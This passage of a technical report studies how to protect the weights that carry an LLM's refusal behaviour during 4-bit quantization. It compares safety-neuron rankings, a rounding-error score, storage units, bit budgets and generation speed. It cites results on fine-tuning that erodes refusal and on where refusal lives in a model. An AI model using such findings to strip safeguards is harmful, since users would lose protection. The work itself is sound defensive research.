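The weakness is that a neuron may respond to a harmful subject without causing refusal. Herring and colleagues found similar differences in base models, which have not been trained to refuse, and the neurons selected there affected the content of the text but did not control refusal. Wei and colleagues found the same problem with attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. More than half of the heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but ranking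 heads by this accuracy was worse at locating refusal than the SNIP method. Information about harm is widespread in a model, so finding it in a neuron or head is weak evidence that the weights there need protection.

The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* claims that safety training teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, much as a classifier chooses between two labels. If so, a few units should be enough to make the choice. The paper sorts units into safety-critical, utility-critical, complex and redundant ones. Complex units serve both safety and general ability. A contrastive score may leave them unprotected because it takes the difference of two scores, which is small both for complex units, where the two scores are large, and for redundant units, where they are small.

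### How small is the safety-critical share?

Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks were specific to safety. These figures gave early support to the idea that refusal depends on a small part of the model. Most later estimates are lower. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) ranked neurons by how much they changed when models were trained to prefer safe replies. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the trained model into the model before that training reproduced over 90% of the gain in safety. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looked for safety neurons shared between languages and trained less than 0.6% of the parameters.

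| Work | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | About 3% |
| Wei and colleagues | Ranks | About 2.5% |
| *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* | Neurons | 2.9% to 5.7%, depending on the model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns, as a share of parameters | Under 1% |
| Herring and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | 0.1% |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Neurons, as a share of parameters | Under 0.6% |

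The shares measure different quantities. Herring and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.1% because that worked, and the others depend on thresholds and on the unit counted. More importantly, the shares describe how few units someone must deliberately alter to change refusal. Protection requires a stronger condition, that errors in all the other weights do little harm.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples weakens refusal as a side effect, and Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the top-ranked safety weights prevents this. With 10 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 53% with no weights frozen and 34% with 48% of them frozen. With 50 examples, the ASR was 91% whether none or 48% of the weights were frozen, and 85% with 67% frozen. Refusal can therefore fail even when the highest-ranked weights keep their exact values. Rounding is a milder test than fine-tuning because its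 errors have no consistent direction. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, by contrast, reports that a model retained its safety during fine-tuning when certain critical components were frozen. The two works select the components differently, which may explain the disagreement.

The methods also locate the important weights in different places. Zhao and colleagues placed 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in attention, and found that refusal depends mainly on the early layers acting together. Herring and colleagues, who examined only feed-forward neurons, found the largest differences in roughly the last 10% of layers. Wei and colleagues found that the top weights for safety and for general ability overlap less in the feed-forward parts than in attention. These results can all be true because each method measures something different, but the choice of method would change which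 weights are kept at 16 bits.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) suggests that there may be no single correct set of weights for refusal. It compares two methods for tracing a model's output back to its parts, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Their top-ranked rows overlap only slightly, yet changing either set makes the model refuse more, while changing the same number of random rows in each layer does not. The best method differs between Llama and Qwen models. Both methods are far better than activation size at finding neurons that a model can do without, which counts in favour of scores that follow an effect through to the output. Redundant routes to refusal may let a model tolerate errors in some of its weights, but they also make a list of the weights in one route a poor guide to all the weights that refusal uses.

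The language of the prompts matters too, because Al Hakim and colleagues found that quantization caused the largest losses in Korean and Arabic. Zhao and colleagues compared safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that the overlaps were typically below 30%. On that result, a ranking based on English prompts would miss most of the weights that refusal in another language needs. *Who Transfers Safety?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, treating the English safety neurons as a hub that contains those of less widely used languages. It reports that training only this hub lowers the ASR across languages. Including prompts in every language the quantized model will handle is an easy way to avoid relying on either conclusion.

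### A score for rounding error

SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, but rounding rarely deletes one. This report's own derivation, given below, applies the same kind of approximation to the change that rounding makes. It is simple, and others may have published similar scores.

Take the refusal margin m for one harmful prompt. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the margin with respect to weight i, and eᵢ the rounding error of that weight. If the errors are small, the margin changes by approximately

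Δm ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + g₃e₃ + …

Some terms strengthen refusal and others weaken it. Now assume that the errors are independent of one another and average zero. The expected change in the margin is then zero, and its variance is

Var(Δm) ≈ g₁² E[e₁²] + g₂² E[e₂²] + g₃² E[e₃²] + …

where E[eᵢ²] is the expected squared error. Each weight therefore contributes its squared gradient times its squared error. Once someone has chosen a quantization format, the software can calculate the actual error of each weight and use it as the estimate. The score is

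rounding score(w) = average over harmful prompts of g² × e²

A weight needs both a large gradient and a large error to score highly. If every weight had the same expected error, the ranking would depend only on the average squared gradient, which is the first term of the contrastive score with the margin in place of the loss. If rounding turned a weight into zero, its error would be as large as the weight, and the score would be based on the same product of weight and gradient as SNIP. For other weights, SNIP's score is based on a much larger change than rounding causes. With a step of 0.10, SNIP scores a weight of 0.70 for a change of 0.70, but rounding can move it by at most 0.05.

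The variance also gives an estimate of how much protecting weights can reduce the shift in the margin. If the protected weights account for a share S of the variance, keeping them at 16 bits leaves a share of 1 − S, because their errors at that precision are negligible. The typical shift is the square root of the variance, so it falls only to √(1 − S) of its former size.

| Share of variance in the protected weights, S | Typical shift that remains |
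|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 10% |

Protecting 60% of the weights at random would give an S of about 60% and reduce the typical shift to 63% of its original size. An experiment that protects that many weights can therefore look successful even if its ranking is worthless, unless it includes a random selection for comparison.

Protecting selected weights should also be compared with using more bits for every weight. Keeping one weight in twelve at 16 bits and the rest at 4 takes an average of 5 bits per weight, before overheads. Storing every weight at 5 bits instead raises the largest stored number in the symmetric format from 7 to 15, which makes the step about 2.1 times finer. Protection does better than this only if the chosen twelfth carries more than 78% of the variance. An average of 8 bits would allow a third of the weights to be protected, but storing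 every weight at 8 bits makes the step about 18 times finer than at 4 bits, so the protected third would have to carry 99.7% of the variance.

### Three weights ranked under each score

This example uses invented numbers to show how far the rankings can diverge. Three weights form one 4-bit group with a step of 0.10, and each multiplies the activation of a different feed-forward neuron. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses one harmful prompt and assumes that the gradients of the safety loss and of the refusal margin are equal in size.

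| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Restored weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Rounding error | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Size of gradient, safety | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Size of gradient, general | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation, harmful prompt | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Activation, harmless prompt | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

For the SN-Tune score, the example also assumes that each neuron's outgoing weight vector has length 1, so the neuron's effect on the layer's output equals its activation.

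| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.12 | A, B, C |
| Wanda | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.08 | A, B, C |
| Contrastive, β = 1 | 3 | 15 | 0 | B, A, C |
| SN-Tune | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | B, C, A |
| Contrastive Neuron Attribution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A, C, B |
| Rounding score | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 | C, B, A |

Only SNIP and Wanda rank the weights in the same order. Wei and colleagues' set difference would select B if it took the top two weights by SNIP on safety data and discarded the top one on general data.

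A has the highest SNIP score because deleting it would do the most damage, but 4 bits already represent it exactly, so protecting A alone would not reduce the typical shift. C is the smallest weight and comes last under three of the six scores, yet rounding it to zero causes 90% of the variance in the shift. Protecting C would reduce the typical shift to 32% of its original size, while protecting B would reduce it only to 95%.

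These figures assume that protecting one weight leaves the errors of the others unchanged. This assumption fails if the software recalculates the scale after setting the protected weight aside. Without A, the largest weight in the group is 0.21, and the step shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. B then has no error, and the error in C falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The remaining variance is 0.0009, which is less than the 0.0016 left after protecting C. When the scale is recalculated, A is therefore the best weight to protect, although its own rounding error is zero. A better score would be based on the whole group's errors, recalculated for each possible choice of protected weight.

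The assumption of independent errors also fails for GPTQ, which adjusts later columns to offset the errors in earlier ones. Restoring a weight to 16 bits after GPTQ has finished could remove an error that other weights were adjusted to offset, making the layer's output worse. The protected weights therefore have to be chosen before rounding, so that GPTQ compensates only for errors that will remain. At 2 or 3 bits, the first-order approximation also becomes doubtful, because a gradient measured at the original weights may not hold after such large changes.

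## Which unit to protect, and the memory it takes

After ranking weights by their importance to refusal, developers still have to choose which unit to keep at 16 bits. They can keep individual weights, or larger units that contain many important ones, such as a channel, a block of a matrix, a whole matrix or a whole layer. Small units follow the ranking closely, but the file has to include the location of each one. Large units need almost no location data, but they use 16-bit storage for weights that have little to do with refusal.

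The table compares the sizes of the units in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The extra storage is the additional memory needed to keep one unit at 16 bits instead of 4, excluding the memory used to record its position.

| Unit | Weights | Extra storage | Record of its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 | 1.5 bytes | A column number, or one bit for every weight in the matrix |
| Channel of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 4,096 | 6 KB | One number per channel |
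| Feed-forward neuron | 12,288 | 18 KB | One number per neuron |
| Block of 512 × 128 | 65,536 | 98 KB | One bit-width per block |
| Value matrix of one layer | 4.2 million | 6.3 MB | One bit-width per matrix |
| Down matrix of one layer | 58.7 million | 88 MB | One bit-width per matrix |
| Whole layer | 218 million | 327 MB | A list of layer numbers |

The value matrix belongs to attention and produces the information that one token passes to another. The down matrix is the last step of the feed-forward part and turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output.

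Protecting large units, such as channels or blocks, is memory-efficient only if the safety-critical weights lie close together. If 1% of the weights in a matrix were safety-critical and scattered at random, the average channel would contain 41 of them and the average block 655, so almost every channel and block would contain some. Protecting half of the critical weights would then mean protecting nearly half of the matrix.

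For general ability, the sensitive weights cluster to some extent. *SpQR* (2023) maps the weights in LLaMA-65B that do the most damage on web text when rounded. Many lie along particular rows or columns, or in stripes that correspond to single attention heads. Others follow no pattern, especially in the feed-forward layers. The map could look different for harmful requests, which are rare in that web text.

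### Single weights

*SpQR* stores most weights in 3 or 4 bits and keeps the other 1% or so individually at 16 bits. To choose which weights to protect, it leaves each one out of its rounding group in turn, recalculates the scale for the others and estimates how much this reduces the error in the layer's output. It protects the weight if the reduction exceeds a threshold. A large weight can therefore qualify even if it rounds exactly, like weight A in the earlier example. In some cases, 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the total error.

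The file stores each protected weight's value and column as two 16-bit numbers, and it also stores a running count for each row. This takes 32.03 to 32.1 bits per protected weight in total, about twice as many as the value alone. The low-bit copy of the weight also stays in its original place, which keeps the layout regular for the GPU.

This extra memory is small when only 1% of the weights need it. In one example in *SpQR*, each weight takes 3 bits, and each group of 16 weights has its own scale and offset. Storing the scale and offset at 16 bits each would add 2 bits per weight, so the method quantizes them too, and they add only 0.625 bits. Protecting 1% of the weights adds another 0.32 bits per weight on average, for a total of about 3.95.

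One step of the method is less suitable for protecting refusal. After choosing which weights to keep at 16 bits, the software rounds the rest with GPTQ and adjusts the 16-bit weights to offset the remaining error. The adjustment improves the output on the calibration text, but it could move a safety-critical weight away from the value that helped produce refusals. Someone adapting the method would have to include harmful requests in the calibration data or leave the protected weights unchanged.

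### Channels and neurons

*Adapting to Any Bit-Width* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents CMPQ, a method that chooses a bit-width for each channel. CMPQ runs calibration text through the model and gives more bits to the channels with the largest activations. For an average of 3.3 bits, it stores the top 30% of channels in 4 bits and the rest in 3. Recording each channel's bit-width adds less than a thousandth of a bit per weight.

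CMPQ also keeps 0.45% of the channels at 16 bits, along with the 0.05% of individual weights with the largest rounding errors. Protecting both makes sense because a channel that is unimportant on average can still contain a few weights that round badly. A method for protecting refusal could also combine channels and individual weights.

Protecting whole channels also suits scores that rank neurons, because each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to one row or column in each of three matrices. The 0.1% share that Herring and colleagues selected would be about 459 neurons in this model, with 5.6 million weights. Keeping them at 16 bits would add only 8.5 MB to a 4 GB copy. Protection would take much memory only if refusal depends on errors in many more weights than that.

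### Blocks

GPUs multiply matrices in rectangular tiles, so they are poorly suited to layouts in which precision varies between individual weights or channels. As a compromise, *SFMP* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each block of 512 × 128 weights its own bit-width. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 256 such blocks.

Because important weights tend to lie along rows and columns, a rectangular block would normally contain many unimportant ones. The software sorts the rows and columns by total importance before dividing the matrix into blocks, which gathers the important weights towards one corner. The model's activations have to follow the same order. Even storing that order as a 16-bit number for every row and column adds less than 0.01 bits per weight.

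Nie and colleagues compared this method with AMQ, which assigns one bit-width to each whole matrix. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on a collection of Wikipedia text. The 16-bit model has a perplexity of 6.15.

| Average bits per weight | AMQ, whole matrices | SFMP, blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17.85 | 13.68 |
| 3.0 | 9.38 | 8.65 |
| 3.5 | 7.39 | 7.30 |

Blocks did much better at 2.5 bits but barely better at 3.5. The two methods also choose their bit-widths differently, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole gap. Still, the advantage of a finer unit seems to shrink as the bit budget grows, and hybrid-precision protection starts at 4 bits.

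SFMP ranks weights by their average squared gradient on web text. Al Hakim and colleagues use the same quantity, measured on safety data, as the first term of their safety score. Replacing the web text with harmful requests would let SFMP protect safety-critical weights in blocks, if the weights important to refusal also lie along rows and columns.

### Whole matrices and whole layers

Popular programs already vary the precision from one matrix to another. The rule for llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format appears in whisper.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, a copy of the quantization code in a related program for speech recognition. For a Llama model with 32 layers, it works as follows:

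- The value and down matrices use the 6-bit format Q6_K in the first four layers, the last four and every third layer in between, 16 layers in all.
- The output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token, also uses Q6_K.
- Nearly all the other weights use the 4-bit format Q4_K.

Q4_K takes 4.50 bits per weight and Q6_K takes 6.5625, including scales, according to *ASHQ1*, a model card on Hugging Face. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists an average of 4.89 bits per weight for a Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.1-8B. So about 19% of the weights must be in Q6_K, which agrees with the sizes of the matrices in the list. The output matrix alone accounts for about a third of the Q6_K weights.

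MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, has a very similar mixed 4/6 recipe. Kaya describes it as keeping the value and down matrices at 6 bits in the first and last eighth of the layers and in every third layer between them. The recipe averages 4.77 bits per weight, compared with 4.50 for MLX's default 4-bit format. If the 6-bit weights also use half a bit each for scales and offsets, about 13% of the weights are at 6 bits.

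Both rules are based on a matrix's type and position, not on measurements of the particular model. A comment in the whisper.cpp file explains the choice to give the value matrix more bits in a 70-billion-weight model. Eight attention heads share the same value weights, so the value matrix is only an eighth the size of the matrix that computes the heads' queries. The extra bits noticeably improve accuracy and add almost nothing to the model's file size.

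Neither rule is based on refusal, and the MLX recipe did not prevent a change in refusal in one of the models Kaya tested. But anyone with a safety score for each weight could add up the scores within each matrix and use the totals to choose different matrices to protect. The llama.cpp tool has an option that sets the format of any named matrix, and Debian's manual page describes another that reads a list of such choices from a file. Protecting whole matrices therefore needs no new storage format.

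Protecting a whole matrix wastes memory on weights that are irrelevant to safety. If 3% of the weights in a down matrix were safety-critical, protecting the matrix would also keep 57 million other weights at 16 bits. Protecting a whole layer wastes even more because it includes both attention and feed-forward matrices, which may differ greatly in importance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, nevertheless choose whole layers, because a single bit-width within each layer keeps the layout regular. Their method, NSDS, scores the parts of a layer separately, then combines the scores so that one very sensitive part can give the whole layer a high rank. At an average of 3 bits, half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B get 4 bits and half get 2. On a test of science questions, the quantized model scored 43.2%, compared with 41.9% for the best of the other layer-based methods in the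 main comparison and 57.8% for the 16-bit model. Choosing the right layers helped, but it did not make up for storing the others in 2 bits.

### Sharing out a fixed number of bits

Once the unit is fixed, the remaining task is to decide which units get more bits without exceeding the memory available. With only two bit-widths and units of equal size, sorting is enough. The software ranks the units and raises them from the top until the budget runs out. NSDS calculates the number of layers directly. For an average of b bits, a model with L layers gets

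number of 4-bit layers = L × (b − 2) / 2, rounded to a whole number

If a 4-bit model has L layers and a budget averaging b bits per weight, L × (b − 4) / 12 layers can be kept at 16 bits. For a 32-layer model with a budget of 5 bits per weight, that is 2.67 layers. Protecting smaller units would allow a closer match to the budget, since protecting two whole layers would leave part of it unused and protecting three would raise the average to 5.125 bits.

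Units of different sizes turn the task into a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value into a limited space. Misra, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *MixQuant*, start with every matrix at the lowest bit-width and repeatedly buy the best available upgrade. Before a correction described below, the value of an upgrade is

value = (error before − error after) / (number of weights × added bits)

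Dividing by size can reverse a ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B, the down matrix is 14 times as large as the value matrix. If upgrading the down matrix removed five times as much error, upgrading the value matrix would still remove more error per byte of added memory.

How the bits are distributed can matter more than how many there are on average. Misra and colleagues compared plans for Llama-3.2-3B that all took about 1.25 GB. Perplexity ranged from 12.4 to 17.1, and average accuracy on a set of tasks ranged from 40.4% to 48.5%.

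They also found a problem with scoring each matrix while the rest of the model is at full precision. A matrix's measured error depends on the rounding in earlier layers, and for some matrices it varied by two to three orders of magnitude between arrangements of precisions. MixQuant therefore averages the error over many random arrangements. It also gives less weight to further upgrades of the same matrix, so that more memory goes to matrices still at the lowest precision, because later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. Chen and colleagues and Al Hakim and colleagues computed their safety scores on the 16-bit model, so their rankings could change once the other weights are in 4 bits.

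To protect some weights within a fixed memory budget, a quantizer can store others in fewer bits. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, which had a perplexity of 11.48 with every weight in 3 bits. Raising the top 1% of channels to 4 bits and lowering the bottom 1% to 2 improved perplexity slightly, to 11.45. Doing the same with 10% at each end worsened it to 11.61. The damage at 2 bits outweighed the gain at 4, even though the method lowered only the least active channels. Lowering weights from 4 bits to 3 should do less harm, but the loss could still outweigh the gain, and a channel that seems unimportant on general text may matter for refusal.

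### Scaling important channels instead

As an alternative to extra bits, AWQ scales the weights of important channels up by a factor f before rounding and their inputs down by the same factor. Without rounding, the output would stay the same, because

w × x = (w × f) × (x / f)

Rounding then introduces an error of at most half a step into w × f, and dividing the input by f divides the effect of that error by f. In the earlier group of four weights, with a step of 0.10, the weight −0.04 became 0. Doubled to −0.08, it rounds to −0.10, or −0.05 in the original units, so the size of the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. On average, a factor of 2 halves the error, about as one extra bit would.

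The method takes no extra memory because the software can build the factors into neighbouring layers. Kaya's AWQ copies take 4.50 bits per weight, the same as copies made by simple rounding.

The benefit has a limit, because scaling up the largest weight in a group also enlarges the step for the others. Scaling many channels in a group would lose much of the gain. AWQ therefore searches for the factors that give the smallest error in the layer's output on its calibration text.

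That text doesn't have to be general. Someone could choose the factors on harmful requests, or on a mixture, which would give some protection without taking more space than a normal 4-bit copy. This would work only on whole channels, since every weight in a channel shares the same input, and it would reduce the rounding errors without removing them. It should suit a small number of important channels much better than a protected fraction of 60%.

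### Average bits for a model with 8 billion weights

With a fraction k of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is

average bits = 16k + 4(1 − k) + overhead = 4 + 12k + overhead

The overhead consists of scales, offsets and the record of positions. For a model with 8 billion weights, each bit per weight takes 1 GB, so the average number of bits per weight equals the model's size in gigabytes.

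| Protected fraction k | Average bits, before overhead | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform 4-bit) | 4 | 4 GB |
| 0.01 | 4.12 | 4.12 GB |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 GB |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 GB |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 11.2 GB |
| 1 (uniform 16-bit) | 16 | 16 GB |

Uniform 8-bit storage takes 8 GB. A hybrid that protects a fraction k of the weights takes 4 + 12k GB, so it is larger than the 8-bit copy when k exceeds 1/3. At k = 0.6, the fraction in Al Hakim and colleagues' main runs, it is 40% larger. If every weight below 16 bits needs another half-bit for its scale and offset, the break-even point rises only from 33% to 35%.

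The record of positions matters more, but only for single weights. It is negligible for channels, blocks, matrices and layers. The simplest record for single weights is a mask with one bit per weight, set to 1 if the weight is protected. The mask adds 1 GB to the model whatever the value of k and lowers the break-even point to 25%.

The alternative is to store a 16-bit column number for each protected weight, as *SpQR* does. This takes less space than a mask only if k is below 1/16, or 6.25%. If the 4-bit copy also stays in place, each protected weight takes up 32 bits in addition to the original 4, and the average is 4 + 32k. The break-even point then falls to 12.5%, and a hybrid with k = 0.4 would be larger than the 16-bit model.

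Better encoding would not save much memory when a large fraction of the weights is protected. If the protected weights lie at random, the theoretical minimum for recording their positions is 0.08 bits per weight at k = 0.01, 0.72 at 0.2 and 0.97 at 0.4 or 0.6. A mask uses one bit per weight, which is already close to the minimum at 0.4 and 0.6.

Quantized copies can also be larger than their nominal bit-width suggests because many programs leave some matrices unquantized. Nie and colleagues list a 4.0-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B at 5,333 MB, about 5.6 GB in decimal units, whereas storing every weight at 4 bits would take 4 GB. Keeping the output matrix and the matrix that encodes the input tokens at 16 bits would account for the difference. Those two matrices hold 13% of the model's weights, so a fair comparison between two copies has to store them at the same precision in both.

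### Protecting weights at 8 bits instead of 16

The 16 bits in the formula are a convention, and 8 would usually be enough. Moving a weight from 4 bits to 8 already removes 99.7% of its expected squared error. Going on to 16 removes the remaining 0.3% but triples the extra memory. With 8-bit protection, the average becomes

average bits = 8k + 4(1 − k) + overhead = 4 + 4k + overhead

The next table compares the two, again without scales. The columns for column numbers assume that the 4-bit copy stays in place.

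| k | 16-bit protection | With mask | With column numbers | 8-bit protection | With mask | With column numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.12 | 5.12 | 4.32 | 4.04 | 5.04 | 4.24 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 18.4 |
| Break-even with uniform 8-bit | 33% | 25% | 12.5% | 100% | 75% | 17% |

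Not counting overhead, a hybrid of 4 and 8 bits is always smaller than uniform 8-bit storage. At k = 0.6 it takes 6.4 GB, or 7.4 GB with a mask, compared with 11.2 GB for a hybrid of 4 and 16 bits without a mask.

The closest alternative to such a hybrid is a uniform 6- or 7-bit format. Under the assumptions used earlier for the rounding score, storing every weight in 7 bits leaves about 1.2% of the variance that 4-bit rounding causes in the refusal margin. A hybrid with a mask and k = 0.6 is larger, at 7.4 bits per weight, and does better only if the protected weights account for more than 99% of that variance. If the protected units are blocks or matrices, the hybrid needs no mask and takes 6.4 bits per weight. To do better than a uniform 6-bit copy, its protected weights would have to account for more than 95% of the variance.

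Protecting a smaller fraction of the weights uses the added memory more efficiently. Suppose 1% of the weights caused 75% of the variance, as *SpQR* found in some cases for general error. Keeping those weights at 8 bits and storing their column numbers would leave about 25% of the variance and add an average of 0.24 bits per weight. Giving every weight a fifth bit would leave 22% but add about four times as much memory.

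## The effect on speed

Weights kept at 16 bits take up more memory and take longer to read. How much the extra reading time slows a model depends on the task. The GPU usually spends most of its time reading weights when the model writes a reply for a single user, but on arithmetic when the model processes a long prompt or serves many users at once.

### Why generation waits for memory

A model generates a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU multiplies activations by nearly all the model's weights. The weights don't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, so the GPU has to read them from its main memory again for each token. It does one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the ratio at roughly one to two operations per byte read.

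*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates from data sheets that Nvidia's H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. For the H20, which has much less computing power, the figure is about 74. Both GPUs leave most of their arithmetic units idle when generating text for one user.

A prompt is different because all its tokens are available at once. The GPU can read a weight once and apply it to every token. Batching, which means generating replies to several requests together, shares each read in the same way. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *The Price of Precision*, estimate the time for one matrix multiplication as the longer of an arithmetic time and a reading time:

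time = the larger of 2WM / r and Wb / B

Here W is the number of weights, M the number of tokens that share each read, r the number of operations per second, b the number of bytes per weight and B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. With 8-bit weights, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when about 295 tokens share each read on an H100, or about 37 on an H20. With more tokens than that, arithmetic limits the speed. Arithmetic can therefore limit generation when the batch is large enough, and memory bandwidth can limit prompt processing when the prompt is very short, as *SPAD* (2025) also finds for modelled hardware.

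When arithmetic limits speed, the slowdown from protecting weights depends on how the GPU multiplies the others. Many 4-bit copies quantize only the weights, and the GPU unpacks each weight to 16 bits before multiplying. A 4-bit weight then needs as much arithmetic as a 16-bit one, so protecting some of them should barely slow prompt processing. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also multiply 4-bit weights by 4-bit activations, up to four times as fast as at 16 bits. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits would lose most of that speedup, making the arithmetic take up to 2.8 times as long as in a fully 4-bit copy.

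### A lower bound on the time per token

For a single user, the reading time gives a simple lower bound:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights / memory bandwidth

The table applies it to a model with 8 billion weights on a GPU that reads 1 TB per second, leaving out scales and position data.

| Copy | Average bits per weight | Minimum time per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 4 bits | 4 | 4.0 ms | 250 |
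| 20% at 16 bits, or 60% at 8 bits, the rest at 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 ms | 156 |
| All weights at 8 bits | 8 | 8.0 ms | 125 |
| 60% at 16 bits, the rest at 4 | 11.2 | 11.2 ms | 89 |
| All weights at 16 bits | 16 | 16.0 ms | 62 |

Protecting a large fraction of the weights slows generation even with perfect software. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits, each token takes at least 2.8 times as long to generate as with all weights at 4 bits, and 1.4 times as long as with all weights at 8 bits.

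Some systems come close to the bound. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, has a nominal bandwidth of 273 GB per second. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) found that models which use all their weights for every token took 1.12 to 1.27 times the minimum time on this machine. For the 8-billion-weight model, the bound is 15 ms per token (68 tokens per second) at 4 bits and 41 ms (24 tokens per second) at 11.2 bits, a difference a user would notice.

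On a much faster GPU, the number of bits can affect speed far less. Han (2026), in *Beyond Bitwidth*, ran Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's B200 with one request at a time. Quantizing the model to 4 bits with GPTQ cut the weights' memory from 15.27 to 5.68 GiB but cut the time per token by only 15%. If the 4-bit software read memory as efficiently as the 16-bit software, reading weights took only about a quarter of the 16-bit model's time per token. Protecting weights would then slow generation by a smaller percentage than the bound suggests.

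Long conversations also reduce the relative slowdown. Whatever the format of the weights, the GPU has to read the KV cache, which stores attention data from earlier tokens. With 4 GB of cache to read per token, the minimum times at 1 TB per second rise to 8.0 ms for the 4-bit copy and 15.2 ms for the copy with 60% of its weights at 16 bits, so the ratio between them falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

### Fewer bytes can take longer

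How close a program gets to the bound depends largely on the kernel, the routine that carries out an operation on the GPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured this on an Nvidia L4 with a model whose 16-bit weights take up 15.23 GB. The 16-bit model took 62.3 ms per token, about 20% more than the minimum. One 4-bit kernel reduced the time to 45.2 ms, and another, tuned for this type of GPU, reduced it to 17.4 ms. 4-bit generation therefore took 2.6 times as long with the slower kernel, almost as large a slowdown as keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits would cause.

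A smaller copy of a model can also be slower. Athmaram and colleagues tested mixtures of precisions on two AMD data-centre processors and a laptop GPU. In 375 of the 1,242 pairs of configurations they compared, the one with fewer bytes ran more than 2% slower. On one of the data-centre processors, the MI300A, keeping more of Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits rather than 8 made prompt processing slower but generation for a single user faster. The 8-bit kernel read weights more slowly than the 16-bit one and needed an extra step to convert the activations.

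These results make it risky to estimate a hybrid's speed from its file size alone. The team's model of running time, which they calibrate on each device, predicted 269 of the 375 slowdowns, while an estimate based on bytes can't predict any.

### Scattered weights, channels and whole matrices

Protecting weights also slows the model down if it makes the layout irregular. GPUs work fastest when neighbouring processors perform the same steps on neighbouring data. A 16-bit weight in the middle of a 4-bit matrix breaks this pattern because it takes up more space and must be processed differently.

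LLM.int8(), from 2022, splits the multiplication in two. It multiplies the input channels with outlier activations in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits, then adds the results. SpQR and SqueezeLLM extend the idea to individual weights, which they store as a separate sparse matrix, a list of values with their positions. For each weight in the list, the GPU has to look up its column and fetch the matching activation, which may be anywhere in memory.

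This works well for a very small share of the weights. CMPQ, a method from Chen, Xie and colleagues, mixes bit-widths between channels and keeps 0.5% of the weights at 16 bits in a sparse matrix. They timed it on Nvidia's A6000. The table gives the seconds needed to generate 128 tokens for one request with 3-bit copies of two Llama-2 models.

| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
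| SqueezeLLM | 3.90 | 6.20 |
| CMPQ without 16-bit weights | 3.84 | 6.84 |
| CMPQ | 3.96 | 6.91 |

The 16-bit weights added 3% to the time for the smaller model and 1% for the larger one. CMPQ was still 11% slower than SqueezeLLM on the larger model. Chen, Xie and colleagues attribute the overhead to handling protected weights and mixed precision. Since most of the gap remained without the 16-bit weights, mixing bit-widths between channels is the more likely cause.

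A sparse matrix is a poor way to store the protected weights when they make up a large fraction of the model. If 60% of the weights are protected, the quantized copy averages 23.2 bits per weight, so with a memory bandwidth of 1 TB per second it would take at least 23.2 ms to generate each token, compared with 16 ms for the original model.

Varying precision between small groups of weights can also slow generation. Nie and colleagues compared SliM-LLM, which does this, with GPTQ at the same average number of bits. SliM-LLM generated 30% to 50% fewer tokens per second for a single request.

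When each channel has a single precision, the software can avoid scattered reads by storing channels of the same precision next to each other. The activations then have to follow the same order. *ScaleBITS* (2026) describes a way to do this without extra work during generation, by rearranging the weights once, before the model is used, so that each layer produces its outputs in the order the next layer needs. The drawback is that connected layers have to share an order, even if their important channels differ.

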